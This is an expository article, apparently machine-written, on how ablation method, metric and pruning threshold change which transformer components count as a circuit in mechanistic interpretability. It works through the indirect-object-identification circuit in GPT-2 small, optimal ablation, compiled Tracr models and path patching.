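# How ablation method, metric and threshold change which components count as a neural network circuit

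## What a circuit is and how its boundary is drawn

A neural network circuit is a small part of a trained network that researchers consider responsible for one particular behaviour, such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains what models do by examining the computations inside them. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. Researchers look for a circuit by disabling parts of the model and checking how the behaviour changes. They include the parts whose loss impairs the behaviour, and the circuit boundary separates these from the rest of the model.

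Circuits matter most in arguments about untested inputs. An analyst finds the circuit that a model uses on some tested inputs. Someone then argues that a new input uses the same circuit, so the test results should hold for it too. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes roughly this kind of argument. (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model contains but does not output.) In its example, a model predicts camera images that show a diamond still in its vault. The plan is to find the normal reason for this prediction on images where nobody has tampered with the sensors, then test whether that reason still applies to a new image.

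*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that also works on new sentence templates, and on subjects and verbs outside the original prompts, but stops applying when an adverb comes just before the verb. Such limits could matter much more in safety work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, raises the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", but adds that this requires the analysis to hold for inputs unlike the ones the researchers studied.

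All of this assumes that the circuit's boundary is settled. Suppose two analysts identify circuits that reproduce the behaviour about equally well, but only one of the circuits includes a certain component. If a new input depends on that component, whether it runs through "the same circuit" depends on which analyst's boundary is used, even though the model is identical.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates circuits for a capability from circuits for a single query. A capability circuit covers a whole dataset of prompts and succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A query-level circuit traces how the model reached its decision on one input. The argument about a new input usually applies a circuit found over a dataset to a single case.

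### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. These scores are called logits. In between, the model keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

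hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ is the embedding, the numbers that represent the input tokens. Attnₖ is what the attention heads of layer k add; each head moves information from one token position to another. MLPₖ is what that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an early component's output remains available to much later components unless something in between cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats any two layers as directly connected, however far apart they are. The model can then be described as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a head or an MLP block, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can take its output as input. A circuit is a subgraph made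 up of some of these nodes or edges.

The full graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and most circuit research has studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, for a total of 156 components. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in its graph: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. This count gives each head three separate inputs. The query and key together decide where the head looks, and the value supplies what it copies. An analyst who merges each head's three inputs gets 11,611 edges from the same network, so the graph depends partly on the analyst's choices even before anyone removes anything from it.

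### Removing parts and measuring the damage

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". This is a clean prompt, meaning one that elicits the behaviour. A corrupted prompt is a similar prompt that the analyst has altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. The usual corruption for IOI substitutes three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is the obvious answer.

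An activation is the set of numbers a component outputs during a run. Ablating a component means replacing its activation to remove the information it carried. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its activation on another prompt.

Researchers find most circuits through activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and a third in which the analyst replaces one component's activation with its value from the other prompt and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the model's answer changes a lot, the component matters.

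Patching activations from one prompt into another identifies components that matter for the difference between the two prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". This picks out the components that make the difference between Rome and Paris, but not the ones that make the answer a city, because the model uses those equally for both prompts.

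To test a whole circuit C, the analyst ablates everything else at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write this as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã) for every activation a outside C)

M is the full model, x is the prompt, a is an activation and ã is its replacement. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means that the analyst sets the activation's value instead of letting the model compute it. F(x) is then the output of the circuit running as nearly as possible on its own. The formula does not specify what ã is or what counts as an activation.

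Faithfulness is how closely F matches M on the behaviour in question. For IOI, researchers usually compute it from the logit difference, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one:

faithfulness = (logit difference of F ÷ logit difference of M) × 100%

A score of 100% means that the circuit puts Mary ahead of John by the same margin as the full model does. Scores can also exceed 100% or be negative. A negative score means that the circuit puts John ahead of Mary.

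The Jaccard index compares two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number found in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of 200 edges each, with 100 in common, have an index of 100/300, or about 0.33. By Mahale's formula, two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small would have an index of about 0.003.

### The 2022 circuit for IOI

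Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the first circuit for IOI in *Interpretability in the Wild*. At the time, they knew of no larger attempt to trace a natural behaviour end to end in a language model. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together they identify the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that John has appeared before, with previous token heads supplying the information the induction heads need. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use the detected repetition to direct the name mover heads' attention away from John. The name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Negative name mover heads have the opposite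 effect, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Backup name mover heads do little copying unless someone disables the ordinary name movers, in which case they copy the name instead.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, using each head's average activation over three-name prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value, which is the figure later papers quote.

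"Everything" excludes the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running normally in every test of the circuit. The 87% is therefore the score of 26 heads plus all twelve MLP blocks in the model. Disabling any single MLP block after the first left performance good, but disabling all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task.

The backup heads show how researchers draw a circuit's boundary in practice. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Several heads then had some effect, and they kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. This means we can't use the circuit's performance to decide which of these heads belong in it.

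They also built a smaller circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few minor heads. It has 13 heads, compared with 26 in the larger circuit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit is better if faithfulness is the only criterion.

The case for the 26-head circuit rests on another test, which Wang and colleagues call completeness. A circuit passes if it and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are disabled in both. When they disabled random sets of heads or whole classes, the 13-head circuit failed and the 26-head circuit passed. But they then searched for sets of heads that would make the circuit and the model behave differently. For the 26-head circuit, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference,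 and the 13-head circuit did about equally badly. The results gave them a reason to include the extra heads but didn't show that the list was complete.

Suppose the backup heads do the copying on a new prompt. The model is then using the same circuit as before if the circuit is defined as the 26 heads, but not if it is defined as the 13. This case is hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues tested a real one that is nearly as hard to classify. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern absent from the original prompts. Some of the same heads were clearly involved, but Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand these examples.

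### The analyst's choices

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set down the workflow that studies like this one had followed. Researchers pick a behaviour, a dataset and a metric; they decide how finely to divide the model; then they patch away as much as they can. They repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or graph until they are satisfied with the explanation, which is an honest description and a rather loose stopping rule. *MechRL* (2026) still gives the same three steps as the standard workflow. Inside them are at least six choices:

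1. The graph. Nodes can be whole layers, heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features, which are patterns of activation that stand for a concept. Wang and colleagues also counted each head once per token position.
2. The prompts, clean and corrupted. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping in different examples with the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit.
3. The replacement value: zeros, a mean, a value from another prompt, or random noise. As Miller and colleagues argue, this partly decides which task the circuit has to perform.
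4. What to remove. An analyst can replace a node's output everywhere, or only along one edge, or only along one path (a chain of edges), and can do so at all token positions or just some. There is a direction to choose as well. One can ablate everything outside the circuit during a clean run and see whether the answer survives, or restore the circuit's clean activations during a corrupted run and see whether the answer comes back.
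5. The metric, for instance logit difference, the share of right answers, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another.
6. The pruning threshold, the cut-off on measured importance below which a component or edge drops out. The 2% rule for backup heads is an example.

Other lists divide the ground differently. Mahale's has eight entries, among them the random seed that picks which prompts go into the sample.

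Researchers have not converged on one set of answers. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies. Two are the IOI study and the paper by Conmy and colleagues, which introduced an automated search called ACDC. The other five are Vig and colleagues (2020) on gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) on how models recall facts, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) on filling in the documentation of a Python function, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) on completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on recalling which sport an athlete plays. No two used the same combination:

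| Study | Nodes | What is replaced | Replacement value | Token positions | Test of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Nodes | From clean prompt | All | Restore circuit in corrupted run |
| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Nodes | From clean prompt | Specific | Restore circuit in corrupted run |
| IOI (2022) | Heads | Paths to find the circuit, nodes to evaluate it | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest in clean run |
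| ACDC (2023) | Heads, MLP blocks | Edges | From corrupted prompt | All | Ablate the rest in clean run |
| Python documentation (2023) | Heads | Nodes | From clean prompt | Specific to find the circuit, all to evaluate it | Restore circuit in corrupted run |
| Later year (2023) | Heads, MLP blocks | Paths | From corrupted prompt | All | Ablate the rest in clean run |
| Sports players (2023) | Heads, MLP blocks | Paths | From corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate the rest in clean run |

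The later-year and sports studies differ only in how they treat token positions, and ACDC differs from the later-year study only in replacing edges instead of paths. The IOI study used one method to find its circuit and another to evaluate it. The metrics, which the table leaves out, also varied. IOI used logit difference, the later-year task used a difference in probabilities, the Python documentation task used the share of right answers, and ACDC used KL divergence.

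Researchers still speak of "the IOI circuit" in the singular, but Makou and colleagues doubt that each model and task has one stable circuit. They define a circuit as whatever sparse subgraph recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, a definition that deliberately depends on the method. The seven studies show that the field has no standard method, but they can't settle the question because they cover different behaviours and, in several cases, different models. Measuring how much the choice of method matters requires keeping the model and behaviour fixed and changing one setting at a time.

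## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

To remove a component from a transformer, an analyst has to replace its activation with another value, the ã in the formula for F(x), because the later layers still compute with whatever value is there. Every choice of ã deletes some information and keeps the rest, and some choices also give the later layers false information. The choice of ã can therefore change which components count as part of the circuit, even when the model, prompts and threshold stay the same.

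### What each replacement deletes and keeps

Zero ablation replaces a component's whole output with zero, including any part that is the same on every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect a component to output zero when it has nothing to contribute. If a head writes much the same large vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that vector. Zeroing the head then does damage that has little to do with the behaviour under study.

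Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set. The IOI study's three-name prompts all call for a name, so a head's average over them can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which one. An average over ordinary web text would also lose most of the information that a name comes next. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference set.

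Resample ablation keeps the information that the two prompts share. It also brings in information specific to the other prompt, so a head that carried information about John and Mary now carries information about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the usual argument for resampling, which is that each component takes a value it would really have on some input. Noise and constants don't guarantee this. The other prompt can be drawn at random from the same task or matched to the original so that only a few tokens differ. A matched prompt shares more with the original, so the replacement preserves more information.

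Sometimes a replacement leaves too much of the model's behaviour intact. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a search for circuits in a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means writing a formula to fit data points. As a baseline, the researchers patched every component at once, which should have ruined the model's predictions. When they used resampled activations, the model still predicted the operator "sin" with high accuracy. If replacing every component makes little difference, researchers can't tell which ones matter by replacing some of them. For addition and multiplication, though, the researchers found resampling the more effective replacement and used only that. Each behaviour therefore needs its own all-components check before any circuit is trusted.

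Analysts usually add Gaussian noise at the start of the network, to the embeddings of key tokens such as the name of a landmark. They then run the model on the noisy embeddings to get corrupted activations. The noise obscures the original tokens, and the resulting embeddings don't correspond to any word.

### An example with two components

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two components, P and Q. P is 5 on every prompt. Q is +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, so the output is 7 or 3.

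In an example prompt, Q is +2 and the output is 7. The analyst removes one component at a time and records how much the output changes. For resampling, the analyst uses a second prompt where Q is −2.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from removing P | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from removing Q | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Circuit with a cut-off of 3 | {P} | empty | {Q} |
| Circuit with a cut-off of 1 | {P, Q} | {Q} | {Q} |

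Zero ablation makes P look like the more important component, because P supplies most of the output. Under the other two methods, replacing P changes nothing, because its average and its value on any other prompt are both 5. Only Q's value varies between prompts. With a cut-off of 3, the three methods give three circuits with no component in common.

Mean and zero ablation also give conflicting results when used to test a finished circuit. If the analyst keeps {Q} and replaces P with its mean, the output is 7 or 3, the same as in the full model, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by this test. If the analyst replaces P with zero, the output is 2 or −2, which is 5 too low on every prompt.

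The result also depends on the reference set used to compute the average. Suppose P writes 5 on the prompts for this task but averages 1 over text in general. Replacing P's activation with the general average changes the output by 4, so P counts as part of the circuit at either cut-off.

In this example, mean ablation and resampling both remove all information about whether Q was +2 or −2, but only resampling puts Q above a cut-off of 3. Mean ablation sets Q to 0, which leaves the output halfway between its two normal values, a change of 2. Resampling from a −2 prompt moves the output all the way to the opposite value, a change of 4. If the analyst had drawn the other prompt at random, half the draws would have given +2 again and changed nothing, so the average change would have been 2.

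Suppose a component R reads Q and writes its square. R writes 4 on every prompt, because Q is always +2 or −2. Replacing Q with its mean makes R write 0, which it never does in normal use, while resampling Q leaves R at 4. An average of normal values need not be a normal value itself, so in a network with steps like squaring, it can make later components respond in ways that no real prompt would cause.

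### Noise and other abnormal states

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares Gaussian noise with token replacement as ways to corrupt the input for activation patching, which restores clean activations during the corrupted run. Token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

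Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, with 145 pairs of prompts. Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise and found that the MLP blocks in the early-middle layers mattered most. Zhang and Nanda saw the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it no longer stood out with token replacement. When they varied how many neighbouring layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates, because token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

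They then looked for the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts and corrupting only the second "John". Token replacement turned it into "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. When they scored effects by the probability of the right name, the two methods found different heads:

| Heads in the 2022 circuit | Found with token replacement | Found with noise |
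|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All of these heads belong to the 2022 circuit, but each method missed much of it, and the two methods missed different parts.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives different results from token replacement because it breaks the heads as well as removing information from them. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the names reversed, because the corrupted prompt is itself a valid IOI sentence. Under noise, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21).

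A repair experiment supports the same conclusion. Since the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, restoring their clean output should restore the answer. After token replacement it did, with a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise the score was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Noise also made one early head appear to harm performance, although the IOI study had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement, with noise only when no suitable replacement tokens exist.

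Natural values are safer than noise, but combining them can still produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and its normal values all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. If the analyst takes the first number from one and the second from the other, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the normal region at a distance of about 1.41. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching of this kind will produce a point outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

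Their proof covers patching some of the numbers in an activation. A circuit test usually replaces whole components, but combining them creates a similar problem. The circuit's activations come from a sentence about John and Mary, and the other components' activations come from a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Every component's value is natural, as Mueller and colleagues require, but no single prompt would produce the combination.

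Grant and colleagues measured three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their normal distribution, though they stress that this alone doesn't make the resulting claims wrong. They call the departure harmless if later computation ignores it, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are dormant on normal inputs. In a pernicious case, the patched model might give the answer the analyst's hypothesis predicts, but by a route the unpatched model doesn't use. Telling the two cases apart in practice is harder than defining them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that the field lacked test cases where the harmful interventions are known, and supplies some, along with detectors evaluated on them.

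### Optimal ablation

The methods so far choose a replacement by a fixed rule, regardless of its side effects. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the replacement that reduces the model's performance least. They want to know how well the model could have done on the task without component A.

Replacing a component's activation can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt, so later layers can't use it. Spoofing gives those layers false information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by contradicting what other components carry. For example, a model that has to name an athlete's sport from three options might still guess right a third of the time with no information. If the analyst inserts activations from a prompt about a tennis player, the model may answer "tennis"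 every time and always be wrong about basketball players. Only the damage from deletion measures how useful the component was.

Optimal ablation replaces A's activation with one constant a\*, the same for every prompt:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

X is a prompt from the task, and E is the average over such prompts. M(X) is the full model's output, and M_A(X, a) is its output with A's activation set to a. L is a loss that grows as the two outputs move apart. Li and Janson use KL divergence for their circuit experiments. They find a\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean, because no formula gives it.

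Their main theoretical result is that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a smaller average loss than the best constant. The average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it could take, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. This covers zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a random prompt. It doesn't cover resampling from a matched prompt, because the match depends on the original prompt and may carry information about it.

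In the P and Q example, with squared error as the loss, the best constants are the means, 5 for P and 0 for Q, because the output is a plain sum. Replacing Q with 0 raises the loss by 4. Resampling Q from a random prompt leaves the loss unchanged half the time and raises it by 16 the other half, an average increase of 8, so half of the damage from resampling is due to spoofing.

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from random resampling, 11.1% of that from zero ablation and 88.9% of that from resampling from a matched prompt. By their account, about two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation does to a typical component comes from the inserted value, and the rest from the missing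 information. The methods also rank components differently. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Whole circuits show the same pattern. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits of about 1,000 edges under each method. Optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than matched prompts, 62% lower than the mean and 88% lower than random resampling. Small circuits can apparently account for more of the behaviour than the older methods suggested.

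The hand-built circuit from 2022 also looks better under optimal ablation. The best circuit with the same number of edges had a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one had a loss 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because researchers chose the manual circuit with a thorough understanding of the model. The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, because it uses a circuit to validate the method that is supposed to judge circuits.

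Li and Janson's sense of "optimal" is also limited, because they count information only if it distinguishes one prompt in the task from another. By that standard, P carries no information, and the loss of 5 from zeroing it is entirely spoofing. Someone who wants to know why the output is near 5 would disagree, since P is the whole explanation. Optimal ablation is a better way to measure what a component contributes within a task, but it can't show whether the parts of the computation that all prompts share belong in the circuit.

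### A compiled model with a known circuit

Disagreements between methods are hard to judge in a trained language model because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used compiled models, which are tiny transformers built from programs. A tool called Tracr translates a program's steps directly into weights, without training, so the analyst knows what every part does.

One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and, at each position, outputs the proportion so far that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each. The program doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP block, which leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP block, the second layer's head and the output.

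The dispute concerns the edge that runs from the input directly to the head. The head uses this edge only for the position of each character, presumably to tell earlier characters from later ones. Positions are the same for every string, so if the analyst replaces the edge's activation with its value on another string, the head receives the same position information and the output doesn't change. By that test the edge is not in the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information and makes the model fail, so the edge then counts as part of the circuit.

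Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this model and a second compiled model, which reverses its input. ACDC tries removing each edge in turn and keeps those that matter. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which nodes it can switch off. Head Importance Scoring estimates each node's importance from gradients. All three use resampling or an approximation of it, but the list of correct edges came from zero ablation. No algorithm fully recovered the list, which looked like a weakness in the algorithms.

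Miller and colleagues replaced the list with the edges that resampling requires. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly in both models, adding every correct edge before any incorrect one as the cut-off fell.

Miller and colleagues also adapted Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring, which originally scored nodes, to score edges. For those two algorithms, the improvement could come from either change. ACDC already worked on edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the mismatch in replacement values had hurt performance.

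This example is useful because it is simple. Only four nodes matter, and anyone can read the program. Even analysts who completely understand its one mechanism can disagree about whether the position edge belongs to the circuit if they use different replacements for removed activations. A researcher who scores a new algorithm against a published circuit should therefore check that both used the same replacement, because otherwise a correct result may look like an error.

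### Circuits under a replacement they were not built for

Two papers from 2026 test circuits with a different replacement from the one used to find them. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains a model so that a behaviour fits into fewer edges. Each round cuts the least important edges and adjusts the model to reproduce its original output through the remaining edges. A cut edge carries the activation it has on a matched corrupted prompt. Senthil Kumar avoids zeros because the measured effect would then mix the edge's importance with the model's reaction to an unfamiliar state.

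In the Python documentation task, the model has to predict the next argument name out of four. The smallest circuits accepted for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B each had a median accuracy of at least 0.97 under resampling. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

Ordinary circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of the edges, so these failures may not be due to the special training, which fits the model to one kind of replacement. The ordinary circuits that withstood a change of method generally kept most of the graph. Senthil Kumar infers that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges. The three examples fit this pattern but are too few to prove it. The circuit that survived keeps about 5.7% of its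 model's edges, while the two that failed keep 1.8% and 2.5%. If the pattern holds, the small circuits that people can understand are also the ones that depend most on the replacement, which is a problem for the whole approach.

The circuits score 0.00, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four names, but the score alone doesn't establish why they fail. The mean values could be steering the model towards a wrong answer. The model could also have no useful information and a fixed preference for, say, the first argument, which would score zero because the right answer in this task is always the third argument.

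Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, looked for the attention heads that Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, with the aim of adapting those heads to related languages that have little training data. They selected the heads with mean ablation and then repeated their tests with zeros. For comparison they used equally many heads whose relevance scores were close to zero. Faithfulness here is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the chosen heads stay active. Knockout is the share of accuracy lost when the chosen heads are the ones ablated. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages over five languages were:

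| | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, circuit heads | 90.9% | 64.0% |
| Faithfulness, near-zero-score heads | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Knockout, circuit heads | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Knockout, near-zero-score heads | 5.8% | 5.6% |

When activations were replaced with zeros, keeping only the supposedly irrelevant heads preserved more accuracy than keeping only the circuit. In Buginese, those heads preserved 93% of accuracy, although removing them lowered it by less than 3%. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads removes interference. They consider knockout, which measures how much accuracy falls when heads are removed, the more informative test here. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the supposedly irrelevant heads did, under both ablation methods and in both model sizes they checked.

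This is decent evidence that the chosen heads matter, but much weaker evidence that they are enough on their own. The comparison under mean ablation also favors the circuit, because the pruning step kept or dropped heads according to a combination of these same two scores under mean ablation. Zero ablation is fairer in that respect, and under it the claim of faithfulness holds only in the smaller model, where the circuit preserved 56.7% of accuracy and random heads from outside it preserved 54.6%. Zero ablation also lowered the accuracy of other circuits, to between 0.33 and 0.51 in one set of tests by Makou and colleagues.

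### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude from X-Proportion that "the ablation partly determines the task". The prompts alone don't determine whether working out positions is part of the task. The same is true of IOI, where they advise zero ablation for an analyst who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for one who takes that behavior as given and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

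Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about corrupted prompts. If the corruption swaps one name for a random one, the circuit's task becomes preferring the right name to a random name, rather than simply producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the corrupted version of every prompt in advance, so that all entries are evaluated on the same task. This makes the entries comparable, but it doesn't establish which corruption an analyst should use.

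One could see this as a serious problem for the idea of a circuit, which was meant to be something researchers discover in a network, like an organ in a body. If the circuit changes with the replacement value, then "the IOI circuit" does not name a part of GPT-2 small, and an analyst can try several replacement values and publish the neatest result.

The reply is that the original question was incomplete because it left out the alternative to compare with. An investigator blames a barn fire on a dropped match, not on oxygen, because oxygen was also there on days when the barn didn't burn. Someone explaining why nothing burns on the Moon would start with oxygen. Both explanations are true, but they compare the event with different alternatives. In the same way, P is irrelevant to why the output is 7 rather than 3, but essential to why it is 7 rather than 2. The analyst specifies which comparison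 to make by naming the replacement.

Another result from Zhang and Nanda supports this reply. When they corrupted only the second "John", patching missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every technique they tried found all three. They suggest that each corruption traces different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps both names in the sentence but switches their roles, while changing the other two names shows where the model handles the names themselves. On this explanation, the two sets of heads can differ without contradicting each other, because the two corruptions test different things.

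The reply works when an analyst can name the information that one replacement keeps and another deletes. For X-Proportion that information is position, and for P it is the constant 5. The reply doesn't work for Q at a cut-off of 3. Mean ablation and resampling both delete everything Q carried, yet one leaves Q out of the circuit and the other includes it, because the inserted values change the output by different amounts. Resampling could be described as a test of what would happen if Q had the opposite value, but analysts who want to know whether a component matters seldom mean that. Li and Janson's measurements suggest that such side effects of the inserted value are often larger than the effect of the missing information. The sceptic is right that this part of the variation comes from the measurement, and a more careful description of the task won't make it a fact about the behaviour.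 Nobody has yet shown whether missing information or these side effects made the two circuits score 0.00.

The sceptic's case is weaker if the core of a circuit survives a change of replacement. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examines how protein language models, which are trained on amino acid sequences, detect repeated segments. The researchers searched for circuits in one such model, ESM-3, using several ways of corrupting the sequences, such as shuffling amino acids or substituting different ones. The size of the circuit needed for 85% faithfulness varied with the corruption, but the circuits all shared a core. The study compared only different corrupted inputs, so it doesn't show whether the core would survive a switch to zeros, which the compiled model suggests can add or remove whole edges.

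A claim about a new input can be wrong because of the information that a replacement keeps. An analyst who studied P + Q by resampling would report the circuit {Q} and find it perfectly faithful. Suppose that on a new prompt Q writes +2 as usual but P writes 0. The output is 2, which the model never gave on the original prompts. Because Q is doing exactly what it did before, the analyst would say that the prompt runs through the same circuit and would expect an output of 7.

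## Choosing what to remove, and in which direction to patch

After choosing a replacement value, an analyst still has to decide where to use it. It can replace a head's output for every later component that uses that output or for only one, and at every token or only at the second "John". The analyst also has to decide whether to damage a working run or repair a failing one. Each of these decisions can change which components count as part of the circuit, even if the replacement value stays the same.

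### Nodes, edges and paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the options with a network small enough to write out in full. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. For an input x, the output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times because it can reach the output by four paths: through both layers, through f₁ alone, through f₀ alone, or through neither.

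Node ablation replaces f₀'s output everywhere it goes, which changes two of the four paths. Edge ablation can replace that output in f₁'s input alone, which changes the path through both layers but leaves f₀'s direct contribution to the final sum unchanged.

The difference is much larger in a real transformer. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has edges to 132 later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the final output, for a total of 145 edges if each head's three inputs count as one. Ablating the head as a node changes all 145 at once, and Miller and colleagues warn that this may have unintended effects.

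A single edge can also lie on several paths. The edge from f₁ to the output carries both the path through f₁ alone and the path through both layers. To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give every path its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If an analyst feeds the corrupted prompt into x₃ and the clean prompt into the other three, only the path through both layers changes. Corrupting x₃ and x₁ together has the same effect as ablating the node f₀. An analyst can therefore state any claim about nodes in terms of paths, as well as some claims that can't be stated in terms of nodes.

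The drawback of path ablation is that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them, then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26¹² paths, about 95 quadrillion, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues leave path ablation out of their experiments because it is often intractable.

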